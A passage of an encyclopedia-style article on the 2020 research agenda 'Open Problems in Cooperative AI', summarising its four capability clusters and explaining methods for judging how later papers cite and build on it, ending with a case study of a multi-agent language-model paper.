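# How later papers have used the 2020 agenda "Open Problems in Cooperative AI"

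## The 2020 agenda and the problems it names

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how people and artificial agents can reach outcomes that leave them all better off, and how AI can help. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) set out the field's research agenda at length. Allan Dafoe of the University of Oxford wrote it with Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind. They sorted the research into four clusters of capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

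A paper may cite a research agenda like this one because it works on one of the agenda's problems, or only to support a statement that cooperation matters. Telling the two apart requires a list of the problems and some sense of how precisely the agenda states each one.

### Origin

The first draft of the agenda dates from August 2019. A short statement of the same ideas circulated among possible co-organisers of a workshop from June 2020 and appeared online on 1 September. The workshop took place on 12 December 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the main conferences on machine learning. *Workshop: Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020) lists nine organisers, four of whom also co-wrote the agenda. Graepel and Dafoe gave the opening talk under the agenda's title. The full text is dated 15 December, three days after the workshop. By then, the call for papers had already described the four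 capabilities and invited work on commitment problems, theory of mind, trust and reputation, and negotiation. The published agenda therefore cannot have prompted the papers at that first workshop, which responded to the call.

Dafoe and colleagues pointed to two related documents from the same year. One was a white paper from the Computing Community Consortium that dealt mostly with cooperation between people and machines, and the other was an agenda from the AI safety community that treated cooperation as one theme among several. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then at Oxford, credits the paper with the creation of a $15 million foundation on its summary page of the same name, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.

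The agenda is easy to confuse with "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", a four-page comment that Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel published in *Nature* in 2021 with Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz. Rohin Shah, who summarised the comment in his Alignment Newsletter, describes it as organised by who cooperates with whom: AI with AI, AI with humans, and humans with one another. A citation of the comment is therefore not evidence about the agenda's four clusters.

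### Scope

The agenda's central distinction is based on the number of principals, the people or organisations whose interests count. AI alignment is the problem of matching one machine's goals to those of its one human principal. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem because the human has priority over the machine. Cooperative AI concerns "horizontal" problems, in which several principals have preferences that all deserve weight, and it takes those preferences as given.

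Solving the vertical problem leaves the horizontal one open. A staff member of the Cooperative AI Foundation explains why in a later post, *Cooperative AI: Three things that confused me as a beginner*. Two groups may each have a fully aligned system that chooses rationally for its own side, and the result may still be bad for both groups when a better one was available. The two problems are harder to separate in practice than in the definition. For example, the agenda's pages on understanding include a review of how machines learn human preferences, which most people would consider alignment research.

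The interests of several principals can agree entirely, conflict entirely, or do some of each, which is called mixed motives. Dafoe and colleagues argue that machine learning has concentrated on pure conflict and left both mixed motives and full agreement underexplored. They support this with their own citation analysis, and they use a count of games to show how rare pure conflict is. If two players have two options each, and only the ranking of outcomes matters, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players share some interest. Yet the famous results in game-playing AI came in chess, go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games are mathematically convenient, because a program can compute optimal play in polynomial time and optimal play carries a worst-case guarantee, but they offer no chance to learn cooperation.

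The authors knew that these problems span a wide range of work, from multi-agent learning to machine translation. They defended this breadth by describing a research field as a bet about which conversations will be productive. They thought that scattered lines of work lacked a common direction and a shared vocabulary, and that too few people were arranging conversations between AI researchers and the social scientists who had studied cooperation for decades. By that standard, the agenda could succeed by leading to meetings and new collaborations, even if nobody solved any of its problems.

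The extended abstract that GovAI published warns about the same breadth. It says that without a technically precise scope, the term could acquire an "amorphous cloud of meaning" and absorb neighbours such as aligned AI and beneficial AI. This concern had some basis. The foundation employee who wrote *Cooperative AI* had collected six descriptions of the field while preparing for a job interview, found that they gave no clear picture, and concluded that people in the field did not agree on a definition. All six come from the agenda or its extended abstract. Because three of them are items from a single sentence about the field's goals, the post's word "contradicting" is too strong, but the descriptions do show how little the original wording excludes.

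### The four clusters in one game

The agenda introduces its clusters through small games and relies most on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 1, 1 | -0.5, 1.5 |
| Row plays D | 1.5, -0.5 | 0, 0 |

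Row gets half a point more by defecting, whatever Column does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 1.5 instead of 1, and if Column defects, Row gets 0 instead of -0.5. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 0, although they would each have gotten 1 if both had cooperated.

Better understanding does not help here, because each player already knows everything about the game. Communication does not help either, because a promise to cooperate does not by itself change the promiser's incentives. Dafoe and colleagues use other games to show where understanding and communication matter. In one, Row and Column would both do best by choosing the same research problem, and Row goes wrong only because Row doesn't know which problem Column prefers. In the Stag Hunt, both hunters do best by hunting the stag together, but a hunter who tries alone fails and ends up worse off. They can solve this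 problem if one hunter can say "stag" and be understood.

Commitment can resolve the Prisoner's Dilemma if it is conditional. Suppose Row can bind itself to play C if and only if Column plays C. Column then gets 1 by cooperating, which leads to (C, C), and 0 by defecting, which leads to (D, D). Cooperation is therefore Column's best reply, and Row gets 1 as well. An unconditional commitment to cooperate would fail, because Column could defect and get 1.5.

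A commitment device is an arrangement that makes such a promise believable. It may penalize breaking the promise or make breaking it impossible, as when an invading general burns the boats so that his army cannot retreat. One party can set up some devices alone, while others, such as contracts, need the consent of everyone involved. One-sided conditional promises can also combine into a joint commitment. In the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states promise the same.

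Institutions change the game itself. The agenda uses the word broadly, to include conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on; norms, the informal rules that a group backs with approval and sanctions; and formal bodies with roles and powers. In the table above, a fine of more than 0.5 for each defection would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player did. Repeating the game can also sustain cooperation, without a central authority. If each player responds to a defection by defecting in every later round, and values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, steady cooperation yields 1/(1 - *d*) and defecting yields 1.5, so cooperation holds when *d* is at least one third.

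The first three clusters mostly address problems from the standpoint of an individual who wants to cooperate well, while the institutions cluster addresses them from the standpoint of a planner who cares about the whole population's welfare. James Fearon, a political scientist who spoke at the workshop, conjectured that changing the game is the harder and more important task.

### The named problems

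The agenda's section on understanding contains little that a later paper could claim to have answered. Its four parts cover understanding the world, other agents' behaviour, their preferences, and beliefs about beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that trusted AI advisers could help people see the consequences of their actions. They expect preference learning to matter for assistants that serve people with differing tastes, and they note that conflicting interests give people a reason to misstate their preferences. They add that reaching a cooperative equilibrium for the first time takes more understanding than maintaining it, since nobody yet has experience of it. The section's most testable remark is a warning that greater skill at modelling others can destroy cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, players who reason far enough about each other's reasoning will defect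 from the start.

The communication problems are more definite:

- Machines that learn to communicate with one another in general domains. Existing protocols are fixed in advance and serve narrow purposes such as e-commerce.
- Emergent communication that humans can interpret. Agents trained together can invent their own signals, but these languages usually lack compositionality, the building of complex meanings from simpler parts. The authors write that much work remains before such methods cross from machines to people.
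- Machines that teach. The difficulty is that a teacher's success shows only after the student has learned, so the training signal arrives late. A chess program that could explain its play to humans would be worth far more than one that merely wins.
- Equilibria that depend on a shared signal, and whether they can support cooperation.
- Honest communication under mixed motives. The proposed means include rules that reward truthful reports, cryptographic methods that let others use data for one purpose only, and norms such as a duty on machines to identify themselves.

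"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" makes most of its requests about commitment in a single paragraph. It calls for languages in which agents can write commitment contracts, with a defined meaning for the actions taken under them, algorithms that find the best course of action to commit to, and predictions of how others will respond to a commitment. It also proposes studying particular domains, such as disarmament, to find commitments that would raise welfare. The following pages add research on reputation platforms, on agents that strengthen reputation systems, and on delegating decisions to a mediator. They also describe smart contracts and tamper-proof hardware as promising tools, without stating a question about them.

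Institutions have the longest list, and the problems differ greatly in size:

- Explore the range of decentralised institutions that promote good collective behaviour.
- Design algorithms that predict which norms will have the best properties.
- Find out how groups of humans and machines devise and enforce norms, and build agents that carry a norm over to new situations and new partners.
- Develop bargaining protocols and tractable algorithms that yield high social welfare.
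- Ask whether the axioms of social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways to combine preferences, suit collectives that include machines.
- Take mechanism design beyond auctions. Mechanism design is the construction of rules under which self-interested participants produce a desired result, ideally by reporting their preferences truthfully. Researchers had already used deep learning to design auctions, and the authors wanted the same for other institutions.
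- Compare the benefits of different reputation mechanisms.
- Let people state what an institution should achieve and leave its design to an AI system, while asking how much transparency they would give up for better performance.

A separate chapter, outside the clusters, raises questions about possible harms. Cooperation can hurt those it excludes, and it can be collusive, as when firms' pricing algorithms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Many of the skills involved are also useful for coercion. The ability to make credible promises also allows an agent to make credible threats, and learning to detect deception teaches it something about how to deceive. Dafoe and colleagues ask which capabilities favour cooperation over coercion. Their candidates include cheap talk, because the listener can ignore it; contracts that need everyone's consent; and aids to honest communication,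 such as trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that can verify observations, and norms against lying. They also ask for test environments that would reveal how coercive an AI agent is, and for a theory of when society should restrict cooperation.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" hypothesizes that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill will, on balance, do good. Part of the argument is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, while gains in cooperative skill add up. The paper concedes that this is more convincing for coercion that only transfers wealth than for coercion that destroys it. The argument also assumes that the gains are widely shared, which research alone cannot guarantee.

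### Uneven wording and its effect on any count

The clusters present open problems in different ways. The pages on understanding mostly explain game theory and survey existing literature, and they do not list open questions. The pages on communication mix explanation with occasional requests for research, while those on commitment put their requests in one place. The pages on institutions contain two passages on outstanding problems, a call for more research on reputation, and a closing subsection of research directions.

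A count of later papers by cluster will reflect this difference in wording before it reflects any difference in influence. A study of theory of mind in artificial agents clearly belongs under understanding, but the agenda states hardly any question there that it would match. If few papers address a named problem in that cluster, the agenda's wording is enough to explain it. The wording has the opposite effect for institutions. Almost any simulation of social norms could count as an exploration of decentralised institutions, whereas only a handful of papers could ever qualify as work on languages for commitment contracts.

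Several problems also appear in more than one cluster. Reputation appears under both commitment and institutions, as does delegation to a central planner or mediator. Negotiation and the design of truthful mechanisms appear under both communication and institutions. A paper on any of these could be counted under either cluster, and the choice would change the totals.

Most of the problems were older than the agenda. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" cites work on emergent communication from 2016 and on learned auction design from 2019. A later paper on one of these subjects may be continuing that earlier work, so a shared topic doesn't show that the agenda influenced it.

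## How the purpose of a citation is read, and how a sustained line of results is recognised

Citation-context analysis uses the text around a citation to distinguish papers that built on a work from papers that only mentioned it, a difference that citation counts ignore. Following an earlier review, Petrovich (2018), in *Accumulation of Knowledge in Para-Scientific Areas*, divides the published studies into two kinds. The first classifies every citation in a set of papers, and the second traces how later authors cite one or a few particular documents. A study of how later papers used "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" is of the second kind. The available reliability figures come from the first kind, so they are only a rough guide to how well the method works on an agenda.

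### The procedure

The analyst begins with a list, from citation databases, of the papers that cite the 2020 agenda. The analyst then removes duplicates, such as the preprint and journal version of one paper, and errors, such as papers that cite the 2021 *Nature* comment instead.

The next step is to find every place where each paper mentions the document. A work appears once in a bibliography but may be mentioned several times in the text. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) calls the bibliography entry a reference and each mention in the text a citation. Finding the mentions by program is hard because text extracted from PDF files is often garbled. *Exploring the applicability of Large Language Models to citation context analysis* (Nishikawa and Koshiba, 2024) used only 181 of its 1,174 human-labelled citations because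 it was limited to papers available in a cleanly structured format.

For each mention, the analyst then records the section of the paper and whether the citation stands alone or in a string of references. Five works cited together after a general statement usually support only what all five have in common. The section is a weaker clue to the citation's purpose. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, examined 1,746 conference papers on language processing from 2025. Compared with the average section, supporting citations were 1.72 times as frequent in discussion sections, and citations that criticised or contrasted were 0.70 times as frequent in background sections, but every section contained citations of every kind.

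Assigning a purpose to a citation requires more than the citing sentence. Jurgens and colleagues give the example of a sentence that describes ImageNet, a large database of images, and cites its makers. Read alone, the sentence is background. But in the sentence before it, the authors say that they built their own data set on ImageNet, so they are citing something they used. In the literature this example comes from, the text that belongs to a citation averages 1.6 sentences. The right amount of context may differ between fields. In *Adapting Pretrained Language Models for Citation Classification via Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a program did best on computational linguistics papers with only the citing sentence, while more surrounding text generally helped on astrophysics papers and on a mixture of disciplines.

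Finally, a second reader classifies the same citations without seeing the first reader's labels. After a pilot on ten papers and two practice rounds, Jurgens and colleagues had two trained annotators label every citation, then settled all the differences. Nishikawa and Koshiba used labels from a researcher and a graduate student, who explained their choices to each other wherever they differed. The final data came from whichever of them had changed fewer labels.

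Before that discussion, the two readers had agreed on the purpose of 71.8% of the citations. This is less impressive than it looks. Most citations are background, so two people who often answer "background" will agree often by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

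A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The two readers agreed 71.8% of the time and reached a kappa of 0.29, which implies a chance agreement of about 60%, since (0.718 - 0.603) / (1 - 0.603) = 0.29. Two careful people with the same manual thus achieved less than a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. Any classification by a single reader therefore deserves caution, and it is more useful if the analyst prints the sentences along with the labels.

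### How many citations carry weight

Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan carried out one of the earliest studies in 1975. According to Petrovich, they classified the citations in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics along five dimensions:

- conceptual or operational, meaning that the author draws on an idea or on a tool;
- organic or perfunctory, meaning that the paper needs the cited work or merely acknowledges it;
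- evolutionary or juxtapositional, meaning that the paper builds on the cited work or offers an alternative to it;
- confirmative or negational, meaning that the author accepts the cited claim or disputes it;
- valuable or redundant, which concerns the importance of the cited work to the paper.

They judged 41% of the citations perfunctory and concluded that this cast "serious doubts" on citation counts as a measure of quality. In a follow-up, *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties*, Murugesan and Moravcsik (1978) reported that reproducibility tests had strengthened the scheme and applied it to more specialties of theoretical physics.

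Jurgens and colleagues simplified the older schemes so that a program could learn them. They gave each citation one of seven functions. Separately, they marked it as essential if it was needed to understand the paper's contribution, or as positioning if it placed the paper in a wider context.

| Function | What the author does with the cited work | Citations | Essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Gives relevant information about the area | 1,021 | 0% |
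| Uses | Uses its data or methods | 365 | 98% |
| Compares or contrasts | States similarities or differences | 344 | 23% |
| Motivation | Shows a need for certain data, goals or methods | 98 | 7% |
| Future | Names it as a possible direction for later work | 68 | 0% |
| Continuation | Expands earlier work by the same authors | 51 | 90% |
| Extends | Extends its data or methods | 22 | 95% |

The table covers 1,969 citations, of which 1,436 come from 52 randomly chosen papers in computational linguistics. The researchers found the other 533 through keyword searches, because citations marking future work, continuation and motivation were too rare for a program to learn from. The table therefore overstates how common those functions are in ordinary papers. Even so, background makes up slightly more than half of the total, extensions about 1%, and essential citations of all functions about a quarter.

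They then trained a program on these labels and some from an older data set, and used it to classify more than 134,000 citations. Its F1 score, which rises as a program finds more of the true cases and raises fewer false alarms, was 59 out of 100 across the seven functions. Labelling every citation "background" would have scored 33. The program found 56% of the essential citations, and was right about 68% of those it labelled essential.

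Other groups have tried to detect meaningful citations automatically. In 2015 Valenzuela and colleagues published a system that separated central citations from incidental ones, and Jurgens and colleagues drew on its features for their own. In 2019 Cohan and colleagues released a much larger collection of about 11,000 citations, with only three classes: background information, method, and comparison of results. They also trained their program to predict, as side tasks, whether a sentence contained a citation and which section it came from. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) lists the program's F1 as 84.0 on the three classes and 67.9 on a six-class version of the data from computational linguistics.

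The lower of those scores may still be too high. Later researchers found that the six-class data contained duplicates and broken sentences, and that test material had leaked into the training examples. The 2019 method scored 49.6 when Li and colleagues ran it on a cleaned version.

Estimates of the share of unimportant citations vary with the definition. In physics, 41% of citations were classed as perfunctory. In Liu and colleagues' sample of 2025 conference papers, 60% of citations merely mentioned the cited work, 21% supported the citing paper's claims or approach, and 19% contrasted the two works. A 1977 study of the journal *Science Studies*, summarised by Petrovich, found that 80% of citations backed up a statement or pointed to further information. These figures come from different fields and classification schemes, so they don't form a trend, but they do provide a baseline for the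 agenda. If half or more of its citations turned out to be passing mentions, that would be normal for a scientific paper.

### Language models as readers

Reading citations by hand is slow, and several groups have tested whether language models can classify their purpose instead. Nishikawa and Koshiba gave the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT nearly the same manual as the human readers, with five purposes to choose from: background, comparison, criticism, evidence and use. It assigned the correct purpose to 61.3% of the 181 citations, whereas answering "background" every time would have been correct for 70.7%. With the instructions that produced its most consistent answers, the model recognised none of the nine "use" citations, labelling seven as "background" and two as "evidence".

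When the same model classified the citations twice, its classifications matched on 90.1% of them, for a kappa of 0.77. This is higher than the agreement between the two people, but it measures only repeatability, because a model that makes the same mistake twice also scores well.

Training on labelled examples improves the results. Koloveas and colleagues compared twelve open models that run on an ordinary desktop computer. The best, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, reached an F1 of about 80 on Cohan and colleagues' three classes from instructions and examples alone, and about 87 after training. On the six classes, training raised the score from about 62 to about 68.

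Accuracy in classifying citations in one field does not carry over to others. Li and colleagues' best system classified 81.9% of citations correctly in computational linguistics but 54.9% in a set drawn from more than 20 disciplines. With a smaller model trained on scientific text, it reached 56.3%. A competing program scored 54.4% on the same set by choosing the most common class almost every time. Papers that cite the agenda are likely to come from economics, law and philosophy as well as computer science, so the mixed-discipline result is more relevant here.

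The most recent test used newer models and only three labels: supporting, contrasting and mentioning. Liu and colleagues had three people label 90 sentences and treated the majority label as correct. Gemini 3 Flash matched that label on 73% of the sentences (kappa 0.60) and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 60% (kappa 0.39). On about 58,000 sentences by human authors, the two models agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In 92% of their disagreements, one model had chosen "mentioning", so they seldom disagreed over whether a sentence was supporting or contrasting.

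The most important distinction for this report is between papers that use the agenda and papers that merely mention it. Mistakes in drawing this distinction can badly distort a count when real uses are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 citing papers make real use of the agenda. A reader, human or machine, who recognises four in five of these will find 40. If the same reader wrongly credits one in twenty of the other 950 papers, that adds about 48 false cases, and more than half of the reported uses will be mistakes. Language models could help to find the passages worth reading, but a person has to check every case reported as a use.

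A newer difficulty is that language models also write citations. Liu and colleagues removed the citing sentences from papers and had six models fill the gaps. Where the human author had been critical, the models' replacements were critical only 35% to 51% of the time. Five of the six models wrote more supporting citations than the human authors had, and the works they chose were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited. An author who accepts a model's draft may therefore publish an approving sentence about a well-known agenda without having opened it. The experiment does not show how often this happens, but it is a reason to look beyond the tone of a sentence to what the citing authors did with the work.

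### Four classes for citations of the agenda

The sections on citing papers sort citations of the agenda into four classes. These classes are original to this reference, and nobody has measured how often two readers would put the same citation in the same class.

The published schemes suit papers that report results. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" offers no data set or algorithm to borrow, so nearly all of its citations would end up under "background". That label would cover both a paper that repeats the agenda's claim that cooperation matters and a paper that sets out to solve one of its problems. The four classes separate such cases. Each is shown here with an invented sentence:

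- General motivation: the citation supports the importance, the name or the existence of the field, and nothing more specific. "Cooperation among artificial agents has attracted growing interest [4, 9, 12, 17]", where the agenda is number 12.
- Borrowed concept: the author takes over a definition or distinction that is in the agenda but could have come from elsewhere. "We call a game one of mixed motives if the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict (Dafoe et al., 2020)."
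- Named problem: the author ties the paper's own question to a particular problem that the agenda states. "Dafoe et al. (2020) call for languages in which agents can write commitment contracts, and we propose one."
- Substantive use: the study's design, model or argument depends on something in the agenda. "Our benchmark has one set of tasks for each of the four capabilities in Dafoe et al. (2020), and we score every agent on all four."

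To identify a citation's purpose, it helps to consider what would change if it were deleted. If the citation supports general motivation, any of a dozen other works could replace it, and often no replacement is needed. If it is the source of a borrowed concept, the paper would need another source, but the study would stay the same. If it is the source of a named problem, the paper would lose part of its stated reason for asking the question, though the authors could still have done the work. If it marks a substantive use, the authors would have to redesign the study or defend its design on other grounds.

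The classes correspond only approximately to the published ones:

| Class | Moravcsik and Murugesan | Jurgens and colleagues | Cohan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| General motivation | Perfunctory | Background; positioning | Background information |
| Borrowed concept | Conceptual; organic or perfunctory | Background; usually positioning | Background information |
| Named problem | Conceptual; usually organic | Motivation; usually positioning | Background information |
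| Substantive use | Organic | Uses or extends; essential | Method, if any |

"Motivation" means different things in the two schemes. Jurgens and colleagues use it where a cited work shows the need for particular data, goals or methods, which is closer to a named problem than to general motivation.

Some sentences fit two classes. An invented example is "We study whether agents can learn to punish those who break a norm, an open problem in cooperative AI (Dafoe et al., 2020)." One reader could class this as a named problem, because the agenda asks how groups of humans and machines devise and enforce norms. Another could class it as general motivation, because the study has no humans in it and someone who had read only the agenda's title could have written the sentence. The rest of the paper may settle the matter. The citation is a named problem if the introduction discusses the agenda's question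 about mixed groups and explains why the study starts with machines alone. It is general motivation if the paper never mentions the agenda again.

A paper that cites the agenda several times takes the class of its strongest citation, in the order of the list above. If two classes are still equally plausible after the whole paper has been read, the weaker one applies. Choosing the weaker class will sometimes understate the agenda's influence, but choosing the stronger would overstate it, probably by more, because passing mentions are common.

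Author overlap, where the agenda and the citing paper share at least one author, does not change the citation's class, but it affects what the citation shows. People tend to cite those close to them. Liu and colleagues found that between 7% and 11% of citations by human authors went to people no more than one co-authorship away, and that the rate was highest for citations supporting the citing author's own work. A substantive use by one of the agenda's own authors therefore shows that the author continued a programme of research, but not that the agenda persuaded anyone else to join.

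### What a sample can show

Once each paper has a class, it is tempting to report percentages. Whether they mean anything depends on how the analyst chose the papers.

Take a hypothetical case. An analyst draws 40 papers at random from a complete list of the papers that cite the agenda, and finds 6 substantive uses. The share in the sample is 6/40, or 15%. The share among all citing papers could be somewhat higher or lower, and a confidence interval expresses by how much. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples, because it stays between 0% and 100% even when the count is close to zero. For a sample share *p*, a sample size *n* and *z* = 1.96, which corresponds to 95% confidence, its limits are

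[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 - *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 40, the interval is centred on 0.181 and extends 0.110 on each side, so it runs from about 7% to 29%. If the share were the same in a sample of 400 papers (60 out of 400), the interval would narrow to between 12% and 19%.

A sample of forty papers would provide even less information about the separate clusters. If ten of them concerned commitment and none of the ten made substantive use of the agenda, the interval for that cluster would still extend from 0% to 28%, so the result would be weak evidence that no such use exists. The interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for misread citations, which appear to be common given the figures on agreement.

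The formula assumes that every citing paper had the same chance of selection. A hand-picked sample breaks this assumption, usually by including too many striking cases. Suppose that 20 of the agenda's 400 citing papers, or 5%, make substantive use of it. Someone who searches for papers that discuss the agenda at length might find 15 of those 20, along with 25 others. The share in that sample is 15/40, or 38%, and the formula gives an interval from 24% to 53%, far above the true 5%. A larger sample picked in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

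The citing papers discussed under the four clusters are a small, hand-picked sample. They can show what a particular use of the agenda looks like in detail, and a single example, such as a paper that built its design on the agenda, is enough to show that the use exists. The sample can't be used to estimate percentages, or to show that a use is typical or more common in one cluster than another.

### Tests for a sustained line

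A substantive use in one paper may lead nowhere. Influence on research is more convincing if it produces a sustained line of results, a series of papers in which later authors use what earlier ones found. A series has to pass four tests to count as one:

- Use. Later papers rely on an earlier result or tool, for example by running its algorithm, testing its prediction or extending its proof. A citation in the list of related work is not sufficient.
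- Outsiders. Some of the people who use the result had no part in producing it. A single group that cites itself for years may be doing good work, but nobody else has yet found that work worth building on.
- Duration. The papers span several years. Any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but a cluster of papers from one conference may owe its existence to one call for papers.
- Progress. By the end, researchers can answer the original question at least in part, or have replaced it with a more precise one. "Which norms work best?" is sharper once someone has shown that the answer depends on the size of the group.

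Petrovich read the citations in 60 articles published between 1950 and 2009 in leading journals of analytic philosophy. He found that the discipline began to accumulate knowledge after the Second World War without a matching rise in consensus, and he suggested that it had split into subfields. A line of research on cooperation could also accumulate results while its contributors continued to disagree about what those results mean.

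In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a rough, large-scale counterpart to the test of use. They measured follow-on engagement, which is how often papers that cite the same original work also cite each other. If the later papers cite the original but not one another, the citations form a star. If they also cite one another, the citations form a network, which Hao and colleagues regard as characteristic of an emerging field. Ten later papers make 45 possible pairs. In a perfect star, no pair is linked, while in a simple chain, where each paper after the first cites only the original and the paper before it, 9 pairs (20%) are linked.

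Hao and colleagues sampled 590 million pairs of papers that shared a cited work and found that about 9% cited each other. Follow-on engagement was 22% lower around papers that used AI methods than around other papers. The study covered six natural sciences and excluded computer science, so these figures are not a benchmark for cooperative AI, but the distinction between a star and a network still applies. If hundreds of papers cited an agenda but not one another, forming a star, the agenda would be a common point of reference for people who are not working together. A network, in which the citing papers also cite one another, would suggest a shared line of work, although a reader would still have to check the purpose of those citations, since they can be perfunctory too.

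Missing citations can also hide duplicated work. Pairs of papers with no citation between them were usually further apart in subject than pairs linked by a citation, but the closest unlinked pairs were much closer in subject than the closest linked pairs. Two groups may therefore be solving the same problem from the agenda without knowing it, and neither would be contributing to a sustained line of results.

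### Whether the agenda stands at the root

A series can pass all four tests without having drawn on the agenda, so its origin is tested separately by looking at its earliest papers. The agenda counts as the origin if those papers appeared after it, cite it where they explain their question or design, and cite it in a way that counts as a named problem or a substantive use. There must also be no older source from which they more plausibly took the question. This last condition is hard to meet because most of the agenda's problems were already being studied in 2020. Papers from early 2021 also need care, because they may have responded to the workshop's earlier call for papers.

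The test can miss real influence. Researchers sometimes absorb an idea so thoroughly that they stop citing its source. The sociologist Robert Merton described this process, and Petrovich counts it among the limits of citation analysis. Someone may also have chosen a topic after hearing a talk about the agenda and never cited it. An author's account of how a project began could reveal such influence. Without one, the agenda's role is unknown.

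An invented example shows how a sustained line of results can fail the test of origin. In 2018 a group publishes a simulated fishery in which artificial agents learn to limit their catch by rewarding partners who do the same. In early 2020 a second group, with no authors in common, runs the same simulation and finds that cooperation collapses with more than eight agents. In 2022 a third group adds a public reputation score and sustains cooperation among forty agents. Its paper opens by stating that cooperation is an important challenge for AI and cites the agenda for this claim, along with five other works. In 2024 a fourth group proves that the limit on the number of agents depends on how much of each other's history they can see.

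These papers pass all four tests of a sustained line: each paper uses the one before it, the groups are independent, the work covers six years, and a vague question about fishing has become a precise one about visible history. But the question dates from 2018, two years before the agenda, and the only citation of the agenda is general motivation. An analyst who started from the list of papers citing the agenda would come to the 2022 paper, follow citations to the earlier and later papers, and find a body of work on reputation, one of the agenda's named problems. Crediting that work to the agenda would be a mistake, because the third group could have deleted the citation without changing anything else in its paper.

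## Citation counts, and citations that serve as general motivation

This section gives no citation total for *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* because no dated figure from Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex was available to check. A total is the usual first measure of an agenda's reach, but it would need much correction before it could serve as evidence that later papers used the agenda.

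### What a total includes

Scholarly indexes report different citation counts because they gather papers in different ways. Google Scholar searches the web for anything that looks like academic writing, including theses and working papers. OpenAlex, an open catalogue, relies mainly on records from publishers and repositories, while Semantic Scholar adds information that its software extracts from the papers. The agenda is a preprint, and the works discussed below are preprints and a thesis, so its citation count depends heavily on how an index treats writing outside journals.

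Citation totals can differ widely even when they come from a single data source. Rankless' *Edward Hughes*, an OpenAlex-based profile page under the name of one of the agenda's co-authors, lists 73 papers with about 2,400 citations in total but only 521 "indexed citations". The smaller figure leaves out every citation from a paper that nobody has cited yet. This removes most of the newest work, which is a severe restriction for a young field.

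The profile also appears to merge the AI researcher with a literary scholar of the same name. It classes 16 of the papers as literary studies and 11 as artificial intelligence, and the recurrent topics include both French literature and reinforcement learning in robotics. That mistake affects an author's citation total but not the agenda's. The agenda's total could still be wrong, because programs also match references to documents and can confuse two documents with similar titles and overlapping authors.

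An author who wants a reference for the importance of cooperation could cite either the agenda or the 2021 *Nature* comment *Cooperative AI*, whose one-sentence abstract urges scientists to "reconceive artificial intelligence as deeply social". The agenda's total omits papers that cite only the comment, but adding the comment's total would double-count papers that cite both. For example, if 300 papers cited the agenda, 200 cited the comment, and 80 cited both, the sum would be 500, but there would be only 420 different papers.

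Semantic Scholar also labels some citations "highly influential". A machine-learning model, which grew out of a 2015 system by Valenzuela and colleagues, assigns the label using clues such as how often the citing paper mentions the work and the text around each mention. The label is an estimate of how much the cited work mattered to the citing paper, not a record of what the paper took from it. The number of mentions can mislead, since the paper below that draws most on the agenda cites it only once, and another that draws little from it mentions it most often.

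### Papers on language-model agents

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 about agents built on large language models cite the agenda. Together with a thesis from 2022, they form a small, hand-picked sample.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) cites the 2020 agenda at the end of the first paragraph of its related work. The citation supports the statement that teams of language models face a familiar tension, because each agent must choose between investing in the shared result and saving resources for itself. The agenda is the first of four references for this statement, followed by the *Nature* comment and two papers from 2025 and 2026, and any of the four would suffice.

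The study itself comes from behavioural economics. Kumar and colleagues had 41 open-weight models play six games in two groups of five. They then put the same models to work in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that made more effort in a coordination game later wrote more accurate reports. The games come from sources other than the agenda, such as Elinor Ostrom's research on common resources, and so does the definition of cooperation as a willingness to bear personal costs for the benefit of a group. Dafoe and colleagues define the subject differently, as finding ways to improve joint welfare, which need not involve personal costs.

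Two of the study's comparisons nevertheless fall within the agenda's clusters. In one game, players could pay to punish group members who took too much from a common pool, which is an institution in the agenda's sense. In another comparison, the researchers prompted the models to think about the other players' minds, which falls under understanding. The prompt moved play 0.035 closer to the best joint outcome, on a scale where 0 is that outcome and 1 is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Kumar and colleagues credit the punishment rule to experiments with human players and do not connect either comparison with the agenda. An analyst who sorted papers by subject would therefore find two links to the agenda that the researchers did not make.

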